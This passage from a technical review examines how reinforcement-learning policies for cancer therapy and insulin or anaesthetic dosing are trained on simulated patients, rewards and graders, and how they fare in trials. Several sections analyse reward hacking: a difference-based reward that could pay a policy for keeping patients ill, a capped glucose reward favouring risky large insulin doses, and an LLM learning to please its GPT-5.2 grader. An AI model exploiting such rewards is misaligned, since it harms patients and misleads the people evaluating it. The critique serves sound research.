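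Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017) tried this with the prostate cancer drug abiraterone in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*. Patients took the drug until their tumour had halved, paused until it returned to its starting size, and then began again. The researchers tracked tumour size partly through PSA, a protein in the blood. Under this rule, called AT50, the cancer took a median of 19.2 months longer to progress than in similar earlier patients on continuous treatment, and patients used 46% less drug. But the trial had no randomized control group, and only 4 of 17 patients achieved long-term control. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* recounts that pauses on a fixed schedule made little or no difference in larger trials of hormone therapy. So any benefit probably depends on fitting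 the pauses to the individual tumour.

Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy*, used reinforcement learning to time the pauses. Their simulator tracks the number of sensitive cells, S, and resistant cells, R:

dS/dt = rₛS × (1 − (S + R)/K) × (1 − eD) − mₛS

dR/dt = rᵣR × (1 − (S + R)/K) − mᵣR

Here rₛ and rᵣ are growth rates, mₛ and mᵣ are death rates, and K is the largest number of cells the surroundings can support. D is 1 during treatment and 0 during a pause, and e is the strength of the drug, which has no effect on resistant cells.

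The two populations compete through the term (S + R)/K. When a tumour has reached 80% of K, resistant cells multiply at 20% of their full speed, ignoring deaths. If the drug then halves the tumour, they multiply at 60% of full speed, three times as fast.

### What the policy learned

The policy receives only the tumour's total size, because no routine test can count resistant cells. At each decision it either gives the drug or pauses treatment. It earns 0.1 points for every step before progression, which Gallagher and colleagues define as growth to 20% above the starting size, and another 0.05 for every step without the drug. It loses 0.1 points if the tumour progresses and earns 5 points for reaching 30 years without progression.

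With the bonus for pauses, a schedule can score higher even if it controls the tumour for less time. Ignoring the discount, a schedule that controls the tumour for 600 days with the drug paused half the time scores 75 points, while one that controls it for 660 days with the drug paused a tenth of the time scores about 69. Some patients would accept progression two months earlier in exchange for far fewer days on the drug, but others would not, and the bonus applies the same trade-off to all of them.

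In the first test, the policy trained on one virtual patient and then treated that same patient, making a decision every day. The tumour took an average of 745 days to progress, compared with 662 under AT50 and 450 under continuous treatment. The gain over AT50 was about 13%, whereas the paper's abstract describes "more than doubling the time to progression".

Policies that made decisions less often during training did better. Gallagher and colleagues suggest this is because each decision then has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from noise. The discount factor of 0.999 may also contribute. If it applies once per decision, a reward two years away counts for about half its value with daily decisions but 98% with monthly ones.

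The network learned a rule simple enough for a doctor to follow without it. It almost always treated when the tumour was above a certain size, 83% of the starting size in one case, and usually paused below it. Treating below that threshold would kill too many sensitive cells, while waiting for a larger tumour would risk progression before the next decision.

### Tests with altered tumours

Gallagher and colleagues then tried trained policies on tumours that differed from those in training.

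| Change to the virtual tumour | Result |
|---|---|
| Different share of resistant cells at the start | Still effective compared with AT50 |
| Different growth penalty for resistant cells | Still effective compared with AT50 |
| Slightly lower rate of cell death relative to growth | Worse than AT50 |
| Smaller tumour relative to K | Highly sensitive, with a risk of early progression |
| Equations in which competition weakens over time | 1,506 days, compared with 1,119 under AT50 |
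| Equations based on cancer stem cells | About 718 days longer than AT50 |

The failures all occurred because the altered tumours grow faster than the one in training and can pass the limit between two decisions. The tests with different equations are encouraging because the policy was not trained on those equations. However, progression in the test with weakening competition meant growth of resistant cells alone. That definition favours a policy that rarely treats, and this one used 93% less drug than AT50.

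For more realistic tests, the researchers used equations they had earlier fitted to seven men whose prostate cancer had progressed in a trial of intermittent treatment. A policy trained on all seven matched or beat the recorded time to progression for each man, although it did less well for patient 25 than a policy trained on him alone. With the specialized policy, time to progression fell by at least a fifth when missed appointments caused delays averaging less than a week, while the general policy tolerated average delays of nearly a month. Even policies trained on a varied group became unreliable for patients outside the range they were trained on.

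Gallagher and colleagues propose giving a new patient one cycle of AT50, fitting the equations to the response, and retraining a general policy on the result, which takes about 20 minutes on a laptop. The doctor would then use the threshold the policy learned. In simulation, this delayed patient 25's progression by 2.3 years compared with staying on AT50. However, a single cycle may reveal little about the resistant cells because they are still a small part of the tumour.

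Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, studied the same seven patients, with a check every 30 days. Under their rule, a patient gets the drug for only part of the month if the tumour is above a threshold. They chose the best threshold and number of days on the drug for each patient.

| Patient | Days to progression: continuous | AT50 | Best part-month rule | Gain over AT50 |
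|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,076 | 1,844 | 2,967 | 1,123 |
| 20 | 1,501 | 1,861 | 2,012 | 151 |
| 99 | 1,293 | 1,498 | 1,541 | 43 |
| 78 | 1,252 | 1,454 | 1,491 | 37 |
| 85 | 682 | 751 | 777 | 26 |
| 101 | 1,302 | 1,487 | 1,505 | 18 |
| 12 | 924 | 976 | 980 | 4 |

Both papers use patient 25 as a main example, but his gain is more than seven times the next largest. For five of the seven patients, even a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the simulated tumour adds only 4 to 43 days. A learned policy that could choose any number of treatment days each month beat the rule for every patient, by up to 180 days.

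Patient 25's best schedule is also fragile. It starts treatment when the tumour reaches 98.6% of its original size, and a slightly higher threshold leads to rapid progression. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a schedule optimized for perfect attendance quickly lost its advantage when appointments were delayed. A lower threshold tolerated average delays of up to a week, but its best possible result was somewhat worse. Optimizing in a simulator does not reward a policy for keeping a margin for events the simulator leaves out.

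Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that a larger tumour has more opportunity to mutate and spread, but their simulator's equations include neither risk. In the simulator, a policy that keeps the tumour large therefore gets the full benefit of competition without the added risk. If that risk is large enough in real patients, the simulator will rank the schedules in the wrong order.

### Checking a tumour model against known outcomes

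Jasmin Fisher, Pedro Victori and colleagues at University College London and in Cambridge tested a different kind of tumour model against the results of a completed trial. Ralls describes their 2026 *Cell Reports Medicine* study in *Digital twins of cancer patients could help doctors find better treatments*. A simulator of this kind could supply a reward, though the study did not use a reward or train a policy.

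The model covers triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors that most breast cancer drugs target. It is a network of 142 genes, proteins and cell processes, each of which can be off, low or fully on. The researchers took 379 links between them from 191 published papers. They then adjusted the network until it reproduced 160 laboratory results from 33 other papers, so its agreement with those results is not an independent test.

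The independent test used 31 patients from PARTNER, a trial of chemotherapy before surgery, with or without the drug olaparib. The researchers set up a copy of the network for each patient's tumour. For example, if a mutation had disabled the gene BRCA1, they fixed BRCA1 at zero. They gave each copy the treatment the patient had received and checked whether the simulated cancer cells died.

| | Model predicted complete response | Model predicted incomplete response |
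|---|---|---|
| Cancer disappeared | 10 | 4 |
| Cancer did not disappear | 4 | 13 |

The model's predictions were correct for 23 of 31 patients (74%). Predicting an incomplete response for everyone would have been correct for 17 (55%). With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy is wide, from about 57% to 86%, so the model probably has some predictive value, but how much is unclear.

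The researchers next looked for extra drugs for the 13 patients whose incomplete response the model had predicted correctly. They switched off each gene in turn to see which changes killed the simulated cells. They found at least one useful target for 12 of the 13, and the model predicted a complete response for 10 of these. Blocking ATM, a protein that helps cells repair DNA, was enough in seven patients.

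Leaving out the wrongly predicted patients is reasonable when looking for ideas, but it does not validate the proposed drugs. The model correctly predicted how the remaining patients responded to the treatment they received, but it can be right for the wrong reason, and the proposals concern treatment they did not receive. Suppose a tumour survives because its cells pump the drug out, but in the model it survives through DNA repair. The model would correctly predict an incomplete response, then recommend an ATM inhibitor that would not help. Coin tosses would also have correctly predicted about half of the 17 incomplete responses, and the researchers could have run the same search on those patients.

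The selection is also impossible for a new patient, whose outcome isn't known yet. A doctor would have to act on every prediction of an incomplete response. In this group, four of the 17 patients with that prediction recovered completely without an extra drug, so adding one would have exposed them to its side effects for no benefit.

The team also studied patients with a similar type of breast cancer who received only chemotherapy. Those with mutations in the 29 genes the model had picked as targets lived longer. This suggests that the genes matter to the disease, but not that blocking them with drugs would help. Showing that requires a trial of the drugs in patients.

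### Paying for the effect of treatment

A patient with a mild illness may do well on any drug, and a reward based on the outcome alone would give the drug credit for the patient's good prognosis. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, instead define the reward as the treatment effect:

reward = predicted outcome with the chosen treatment − predicted outcome with a conservative reference treatment

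In the researchers' synthetic patients, the conservative option appears to be a placebo. A neural network fitted to past treatment data predicts both outcomes. They rescale the reward using its average and spread in the training data, and a learned patient model supplies the next state. A training penalty reduces confounding, but only from recorded information.

Subtracting a reference makes sense when comparing treatments for one patient at one moment, but it can reward the wrong behaviour in a policy that plans ahead. Suppose an ill patient has a predicted outcome of 0.5 with the drug and 0.3 with the reference, while a recovered patient has 0.9 with either. A reward based on the outcome favours recovery. A reward based on the difference is 0.2 per step while the patient stays ill and zero after recovery, so a policy could collect more reward by keeping the patient ill enough to benefit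 from the drug. The experiments may have avoided this problem, because the formula printed in the paper rescales the predicted outcome without subtracting the reference.

The system uses five networks that each estimate the long-term value of every treatment. For each treatment, it divides the standard deviation of the five estimates by the absolute value of their mean. It then applies the tanh function to the largest of these ratios and asks an expert if the result is above 0.2.

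This measure depends heavily on how close the average estimate is to zero. Estimates of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 give 0.07, which is too low to trigger a question. Estimates of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.61, which is high enough, although the networks' estimates differ by only a tenth as much. A treatment that the policy would never choose can also trigger a question.

*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the records of 587 women with ovarian cancer. Its reward depends on whether the patient becomes tumour-free.

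| | Synthetic patients | Ovarian cancer records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 587 |
| Patients held back for testing | 1,000 | 59 |
| Possible treatments | 5 | 47 combinations |
| Return of the new policy | 37.73 | 33.26 |
| Return of the best alternative | 37.51 | 14.06 |
| Share of decisions referred to an expert | 13.1% | 39.9% |

On synthetic patients, the new policy barely beat the best alternative. The researchers measured the returns inside the fitted patient model, although they could have tested the policy directly on the program they had written to generate the patients. Oberst and Sontag's sepsis experiment showed how much the results of these two tests can differ.

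The gap is much larger for ovarian cancer, but these returns also come from the fitted model and do not match the records. The women had about four recorded treatments each, and a treatment could earn at most 1 point before rescaling. Even after rescaling, four treatments would total less than 10. A return of 33 therefore requires simulated treatment far longer than the records, or predicted rewards far above any in them. The patient model also limits each variable to a change of 0.05 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. This prevents implausible jumps in blood pressure, but a tumour status recorded as 0 or 1 would need 20 steps to change.

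In both sets of experiments, the "expert" was a previously trained outcome model rather than a person, so asking it for help could not correct errors that it shared with the reward.

Qin, Sood and colleagues also compared the policy's advice with the recorded treatment in five of the ovarian cancer cases and found that it matched in all five. The system allows only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give in similar situations, which makes agreement more likely. In two of the cases, the patient still had a tumour at the recorded follow-up, so matching the doctor's choice in those cases is not evidence of good advice. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the system at other hospitals or on new patients.

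### Asking for facts before recommending a drug

A reward can also come from records without any model of how the disease progresses. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) built an environment from the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. A language model starts with a one-line summary and has five turns to request facts, such as the cancer's stage or a gene test result, and recommend a first treatment. The patient's condition does not change during these turns.

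A search program answers each of the model's questions with the closest entry in the chart. If the chart lacks the requested test, the program returns a different entry instead of reporting that the result is missing. It rejects questions that require a judgement, such as whether the patient is fit for chemotherapy.

When the model finishes, GPT-5.2 compares its work with the original oncologist's decision and awards three scores from 0 to 5. The reward is

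(information + regimen + reasoning)/15 − penalties

The regimen is the choice of drugs. The penalties are 0.2 for a formatting error and 0.4 for running out of turns without a recommendation. A program can check exactly whether either penalty applies, but it can check only some of what the three scores measure.

| Score | What a program could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which facts the model requested | Whether they were enough, and whether it should have stopped sooner |
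| Regimen | Whether the drugs match the record | Whether different drugs would be as good |
| Reasoning | Whether the facts it cites match the chart | Whether they justify the choice |

With equal weights, a dangerous regimen can get a higher total than an exact match. The regimen itself scores 0, but full marks for information and reasoning would bring the total to 0.67. An exact match with 2 points for each of the others would get 0.60. A sensible grader would probably mark down the reasoning behind a dangerous choice, but the formula does not require it.

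Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds up each answer's scores before comparing answers, so a well-researched wrong choice and a poorly researched right one count as equal if their totals match. GDPO compares answers on each score separately and then combines the results. If only one answer in a group names the right drugs, that answer gets a large advantage on the drug-choice score. The table gives averages for 142 patients held back from training.

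| Model | Reward | Information | Regimen | Reasoning | Finished in time | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.339 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 1.93 | 86% | 9.0 |
| Llama with GRPO | 0.571 | 2.75 | 3.37 | 2.69 | 96% | 4.3 |
| Llama with GDPO | 0.609 | 2.95 | 3.45 | 2.79 | 99% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.512 | 2.98 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 83% | 38.4 |

The small Llama model trained with GDPO beat GPT-5.2 by 0.096, but about two-thirds of that lead comes directly from the penalty for not finishing. GPT-5.2 asked 38 questions per patient and ran out of turns in a sixth of its attempts, and an attempt with no recommendation also scores 0 for the regimen. Without those zeros, GPT-5.2 averages about 3.3 for its regimens and the Llama model about 3.5. The evidence that training taught Llama to finish within five turns is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that it taught Llama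 oncology. The same is true of GLM-4-9B, another small model, whose reward rose from −0.02 to 0.53 with GRPO as its completion rate rose from 23% to 97%.

Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the cases under the same rules. They averaged 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model, though Chen and colleagues consider the group too small to show that the model performs as well as a clinician. The oncologists' regimens scored only 2.9 out of 5. Either qualified doctors often disagree with the recorded choice, or five turns were too few to reach it. In both cases, a higher score may reflect familiarity with one hospital's habits more than better treatment.

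### Pleasing the grader

In this study, GPT-5.2 extracted the doctors' decisions from their notes, graded the model during training, graded the final test and was also one of the models tested. A model trained on GPT-5.2's grades can learn to write what GPT-5.2 scores highly. For example, the instructions for grading reasoning reserve full marks for answers that use every critical fact and explain why they exclude the alternatives. A model could learn to add a paragraph that does this to every answer, whether or not those facts influenced its choice. Testing on new patients would not reveal this, because the same grader would reward it again.

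The results suggest that this is not the main source of the improvement. Training raised the regimen score by about 1.6 points and each of the other scores by less than 0.9, and the regimen is the easiest part to compare with the record. GPT-5.2 also kept the lead on information and reasoning, where scoring depends more on the grader's judgement, although the grader may give higher scores to answers like its own.

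But a model can also raise its regimen score by recommending the most common regimen every time, without learning to fit treatment to the patient. For colon cancer that might be FOLFOX, a standard chemotherapy combination, and the grader gives substantial credit for equivalent regimens. Chen and colleagues do not report how well this strategy would score. That score, together with grades from oncologists who did not know which model wrote each answer, would show more clearly what the training achieved.

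ResidencyRL, the Google system that trains on simulated consultations, also relies on a grader, but its developers can generate as many patients as they need. Chen and colleagues had only 665 patients for training and no conversations with them, but the facts and treatment decisions in their data came from real care. In both environments, a model can get a perfect score without any evidence that its treatment would have worked.

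## Simulator-trained dosing systems in hospital patients

Very few policies trained on simulated patients have been tested on real ones, which is the only way to show whether their advice works. One exception is RL-DITR, which recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system was developed from old records and then tested in a five-day trial on a ward in Shanghai.

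### A patient model built from ward records

Wang and colleagues used the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering 119,941 days of treatment between 2013 and 2021. The patients were on endocrinology wards for glucose control. They had no acute illness or surgery and injected insulin instead of using a pump.

The patient model is a transformer that condenses a patient's history into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. It uses this state and a dose of 1 to 40 units to compute the next state, then predicts the next glucose reading and whether it will be in range. Each day has seven steps (before and after each meal, and at bedtime), so running the model for seven steps forecasts the following day.

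The predicted glucose was off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL) in patients held out from training and 2.28 mmol/L in an external test set. The target range, 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, is only 6.1 mmol/L wide. If a patient's forecast was 5.5 mmol/L, which is within range, an average error would put the true value at about 7.6 or 3.4 mmol/L, and the lower value is hypoglycaemic.

These tests cover only the doses that doctors chose, and the records are confounded much like those for sepsis. Doctors give more insulin to patients whose glucose is hard to bring down, so the model may underestimate how much each unit lowers glucose. In that case, a policy trained on the model would tend to give too much insulin.

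### The reward and its floor

The reward uses the same glucose risk index as many of the type 1 diabetes controllers. A reading below 70 mg/dL scores −1. Any other reading g scores

reward = 1 − min(risk(g), 15.5) / 7.75

The paper's printed formula is missing a pair of brackets, so it would give every reading a score of −1. Restoring the brackets gives the following scores.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward |
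|---|---|
| 40 | −1 |
| 69 | −1 |
| 70 | 0 |
| 112 | 1 |
| 180 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.5 |
| 219 | −1 |
| 400 | −1 |

Because the score cannot fall below −1, a reading of 40 scores no worse than one of 219. Suppose a patient is at 300, and a cautious dose would bring the next reading to 230, for a score of −1. A large dose would bring it to 112 half the time and to 40 the other half, for an average score of zero. The reward for the next reading therefore favours the large dose, although doctors would not take that risk.

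### Staying close to the doctors

Wang and colleagues did not train on this reward alone. The quantity that training minimizes has three parts:

L = L_records + ε₁ L_simulated + ε₂ L_doctors

The first part raises the probability of a doctor's dose if good glucose readings followed it. The second does the same for doses that the policy tried on the patient model. The third penalizes the difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's, which discourages the kind of gamble described above.

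Suppose, as an invented example, that the patient model adds 0.4 points of reward for each extra unit of insulin, and the penalty is 0.1 times the square of the difference from the doctor's dose. The total score is highest at 2 units above the doctor's dose, where the added reward is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.4. If the added reward comes from an error in the patient model, the penalty has limited the overdose to 2 units. But if the patient needs 8 more units, the penalty has blocked three-quarters of the needed increase. The penalty is the same in both cases, so making it stronger reduces the benefit along with the risk.

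The penalty also leaves some room for exploitation because it needs a doctor's dose for comparison, and there isn't one once a simulated patient has departed from the recorded course. In addition, the finished system plans a day ahead by drawing sequences of doses from the policy and keeping those for which the patient model predicts the highest return. The candidates resemble doctors' doses, but the system can still choose ones whose return the model overestimates.

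The policy's doses stayed close to the doctors', with an average difference of 1.10 units on the internal test set. Wang and colleagues present this figure as accuracy, but it measures agreement with the doctors, so a policy that copied them exactly would score perfectly without improving treatment. The study also found that glucose control was best in patients whose actual doses were near the system's recommendations. As with the AI Clinician, this may only mean that patients who are hard to treat receive unusual doses.

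### Expert review before the trial

Wang and colleagues next had specialists judge the advice in three rounds.

| Round | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients at a hospital that supplied training records | 226 doses for 40 patients | Average distance from the experts' dose: 1.18 units for RL-DITR, 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for mid-level doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors |
| Past patients at another hospital | 40 cases | Experts preferred RL-DITR's plan to the treating doctor's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% on a second review |
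| Current patients on the ward | 40 plans | Doctors found about 70% acceptable at first review and adopted 77.5% at the second |

In the first round, all three experts came from Zhongshan Hospital, which had also supplied training records, so some of the agreement may reflect its usual practice. The second round is more convincing because the reviewers did not know which plan was the doctor's, and the treating doctors were themselves board-certified endocrinologists. But no patient received the plans in either round, so the experts could only judge them by their expected effects. Wang and colleagues attribute the third round's higher adoption to growing trust, which can grow whether or not the doses are good.

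A system can do well in such reviews without a patient simulator. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained an insulin policy directly on the records of 5,228 patients. In the internal test, its hourly doses differed from those of two endocrinologists by an average of 0.90 units, while the doses patients had received differed by 1.97. Intensive-care specialists who did not know the source of each plan rated the policy's plans at least as highly as those of senior colleagues. The team tested the policy by off-policy evaluation and expert review, without using it to treat anyone. Their results suggest that RL-DITR's good reviews are weak evidence for the value of its simulator.

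### Sixteen patients, five days

Between June and October 2022, RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 inpatients at Zhongshan Hospital for up to five days each. A doctor set the first day's doses. After that, the doctor in charge confirmed or rejected the system's recommendations twice a day. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
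| Mean glucose from finger-prick tests (mmol/L) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Glucose control improved substantially with almost no increase in hypoglycemia. However, this was a single-arm trial with every patient receiving the system's advice, so it did not measure how they would have done without it. Standard hospital meals at regular times and glucose tests seven times a day may have contributed to the improvement. The patients had also been admitted because their glucose control was poor, and people selected at such a time tend to improve somewhat under any treatment.

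The best available estimate of results under ordinary care comes from the paper's sample-size calculation. Using earlier studies and the hospital's past patients, Wang and colleagues assumed that glucose would start at about 11 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L once clinicians had adjusted the insulin. With RL-DITR, it started at 11.1 and fell by 2.5. On that comparison, the system did as well as doctors would have, which would be useful on a ward with few specialists, but the trial provides no evidence that it did better.

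No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but with only 16 patients, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. Doctors also rejected about one in ten recommendations, and the rejected ones may have included the most dangerous. The trial's safety results therefore reflect the software and doctors working together.

Wang and colleagues do not report what the patient model predicted for these 16 people. Comparing those predictions with the actual outcomes would have tested the patient model on doses that the policy had chosen, which was not possible with the old records.

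### The randomized trial of iNCDSS

Several of the same researchers also ran a randomized trial of a different insulin adviser, iNCDSS. Readers could easily mistake this trial for a larger test of RL-DITR. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to two groups. Doctors received recommendations from iNCDSS in one group, while endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience chose the doses themselves in the other.

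Over five days, the iNCDSS patients spent 76.4% of their time in range, compared with 73.6% for the endocrinologists' patients. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). iNCDSS met the researchers' preset criterion for noninferiority, meaning not unacceptably worse, because the interval excluded a deficit of 6 points or more. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia.

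Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS as a machine-learning system that uses electronic health records. They don't mention a patient simulator or a reward, and they cite a separate 2023 paper for its development, not the one on RL-DITR. The result is therefore not evidence for training on simulated rewards.

Time in range was 76.4% with the software and nearly as high with endocrinologists on the same wards. Without this control group, the result would have seemed to be due to the software. Doctors accepted 752 of the 760 recommendations, which suggests that the software seldom surprised them. That is reassuring about safety, but it left the software little opportunity to do much better than the doctors would have alone.

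### An anaesthetic controller, from simulation to volunteers

The clearest comparison of simulated and real results is in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014). Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues trained a controller entirely on a simulated patient, then used it to anaesthetize 15 healthy volunteers in an operating room at Stanford.

Propofol is an anaesthetic that doctors give through a vein. The controller adjusted the flow every five seconds to hold a volunteer at a chosen score on the bispectral index, which runs from 100 (awake) to 0 (no measurable brain activity) and comes from electrodes on the scalp. The simulator combined published equations for how propofol spreads through the body with a small network that converted its concentration into an index score. The reward at each step was

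reward = −|measured score − target score|

Training took 50 million simulated episodes. The simulated patient was always a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kg, but the speed at which propofol reached his brain varied by up to 25% between episodes, an early use of domain randomization.

The discount factor was 0.69 for every five seconds, so a reward one minute after a dose counted for about 1% of its full value. Propofol's effect peaks after 2.7 minutes, so the controller had to learn mostly from the first signs of a response, but the short horizon also left the simulator's errors little time to accumulate.

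Before treating volunteers, the researchers tested the controller on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in age, size and sensitivity to the drug, and who sometimes reacted to simulated surgery. They decided in advance that the controller should keep the index within 5 points of the target at least 80% of the time.

| Group | Target score | Median share of time within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated patients | 40, 50 and 60 in turn | 82.4% |
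| 15 volunteers | 60 | 89.1% |
| 15 volunteers | 40 | 67.2% |

Under lighter anaesthesia, at a target of 60, control was better in the volunteers than in the simulated patients. At 40, it was much worse than the simulation had suggested, and only two of the 15 volunteers met the 80% standard. Moore and colleagues describe this as narrowly missing the goal, which understates the shortfall. One volunteer was coughing from a cold, but excluding that person would barely change the median. The simulated figure combines three targets, so it may hide some of the same weakness at 40.

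In earlier pilot sessions with volunteers, the index had swung back and forth around the target because of noise and delays in the measurement, so the researchers changed how the controller processed its inputs.

The simulator's predictions for individual volunteers were often far off, but the controller usually worked anyway because it received a new measurement every five seconds and could correct the dose. RL-DITR has far fewer chances to correct a dose, because injected insulin acts for hours and the next finger-prick test may come only after harm has begun. A simulator that is good enough for training one controller may therefore be dangerous for training another.

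### A network that copied its teacher

The University of Virginia's neural-network artificial pancreas learned from far more simulated experience, but without a reward. It learned to reproduce an existing controller's doses over about 4.5 million simulated days, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomized trials.

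UVA (2024) reported a trial in which 15 adults each spent one 20-hour hotel session on the network and another on the original controller, in random order. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.3% with the original controller. When both programs received identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units per hour. The network needed about a sixth of the original controller's computing time, which matters for a program that has to run inside a pump.

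Errors in the simulator do less harm in this kind of training. The simulator only has to generate a wide variety of situations, because the correct dose in each one is whatever the original controller would give, which a program can compute exactly. If the simulated patient responds unrealistically to insulin, the network still learns the original controller's dose for the readings it receives. Like LLM-T1D's language models, though, the network also copies the faults of what it learns from.

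UVA describes a later artificial pancreas that lets users try settings, such as how much insulin the pump releases overnight, on a computer model of their own body before applying them. Because the user chooses the settings, no policy has learned to exploit the model, but a wrong forecast could still mislead the user.

Reinforcement learning remains rare in trials of insulin dosing. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a proof-of-concept trial of a reinforcement learning adviser for people with type 1 diabetes. A June 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, still classes these methods as "emerging research tools". Rodrigues and colleagues searched for trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including the iNCDSS and Virginia trials.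 None is described as testing a policy trained on a simulated reward. Their review concludes that AI systems mostly matched existing care without clearly surpassing it.

### What regulators ask

In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator for one purpose, preclinical testing of controllers. Its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions takes the same approach to models in general, judging each for a specific use. A manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how heavily the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires stronger evidence, such as comparisons with measurements in patients.

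By this standard, a simulator accepted for screening controllers would need stronger evidence before it could replace a clinical trial. The guidance covers models built from physics or physiology and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It would apply to the equations behind the UVA/Padova simulator but not to RL-DITR's learned patient model, even though the learned model needs at least as much scrutiny.

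The treatment adviser may also count as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A controller that runs a pump on its own is not exempt. An adviser like RL-DITR would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because a doctor cannot easily trace how a transformer arrived at a dose of 14 units. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the professional must still be able to review the basis for it.

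Researchers who test an unapproved device on people in the United States may need the FDA's permission first. The protocol for the Virginia trial, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), lists both the network and the original controller as investigational devices, even though the original had already been tested in three randomized trials.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices, in areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers still have to comply with the EU's existing medical device rules.

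### A trial that would test the simulator

A trial of a simulator-trained adviser could begin with a silent phase, in which the adviser computes a dose for every patient on the ward but the doctors don't see it. This would reveal missing data, software faults and absurd doses before they could harm patients. Researchers could also measure how often the adviser's doses differ from the doctors'. If they almost never differ, a trial of patient outcomes would have little effect to detect.

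The next stage would randomly assign patients to the adviser or usual care and review doses equally often in both groups. In one of the trials that Rodrigues and colleagues describe, patients reported their glucose to a voice assistant, which adjusted their insulin using clinician-approved rules. Glucose came under control in 81.3% of them, compared with 25.0% under standard care. But the assistant changed the dose an average of 7.3 times and the clinicians 1.6 times, so reviewing the dose more often could explain much of the benefit.

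A third group would show whether the simulated reward had improved the advice. Its patients would be treated with advice from a version of the same network trained only on doctors' doses, without that reward. If both versions did equally well, any benefit would be due to imitating doctors. To keep doctors from applying one version's advice to patients in another group, the researchers could randomize whole wards instead of individuals, though they would then need more patients.

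Even a simple comparison requires more patients than the existing trials recruited. Ying and colleagues assumed that time in range would have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between patients, but it was above 16. At that level, a trial of two equally good treatments would need about 120 patients per group, before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of meeting their 6-point standard. Detecting a difference in severe hypoglycaemia would take far more patients because it is rare.

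The trial should also last longer than five days. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a 12-week trial of an app that adjusted insulin weekly for people with type 1 diabetes. HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over two or three months, fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the app and from 8.6% to 8.5% with an ordinary dose calculator. A hospital trial could follow patients for a similar period after discharge and count infections, readmissions and episodes of severely low glucose.

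Before the first patient enrolls, the researchers should give someone outside the team the simulator's predictions for each group and for the difference between the groups. Suppose the simulator predicts a mean glucose of 8.0 mmol/L with the adviser and 9.0 with usual care, and the trial finds 8.5 and 8.6. Both predictions are within 0.5 mmol/L of the results, a much smaller error than RL-DITR's patient model makes on a single reading. But the predicted benefit of 1.0 mmol/L is ten times the 0.1 found in the trial.
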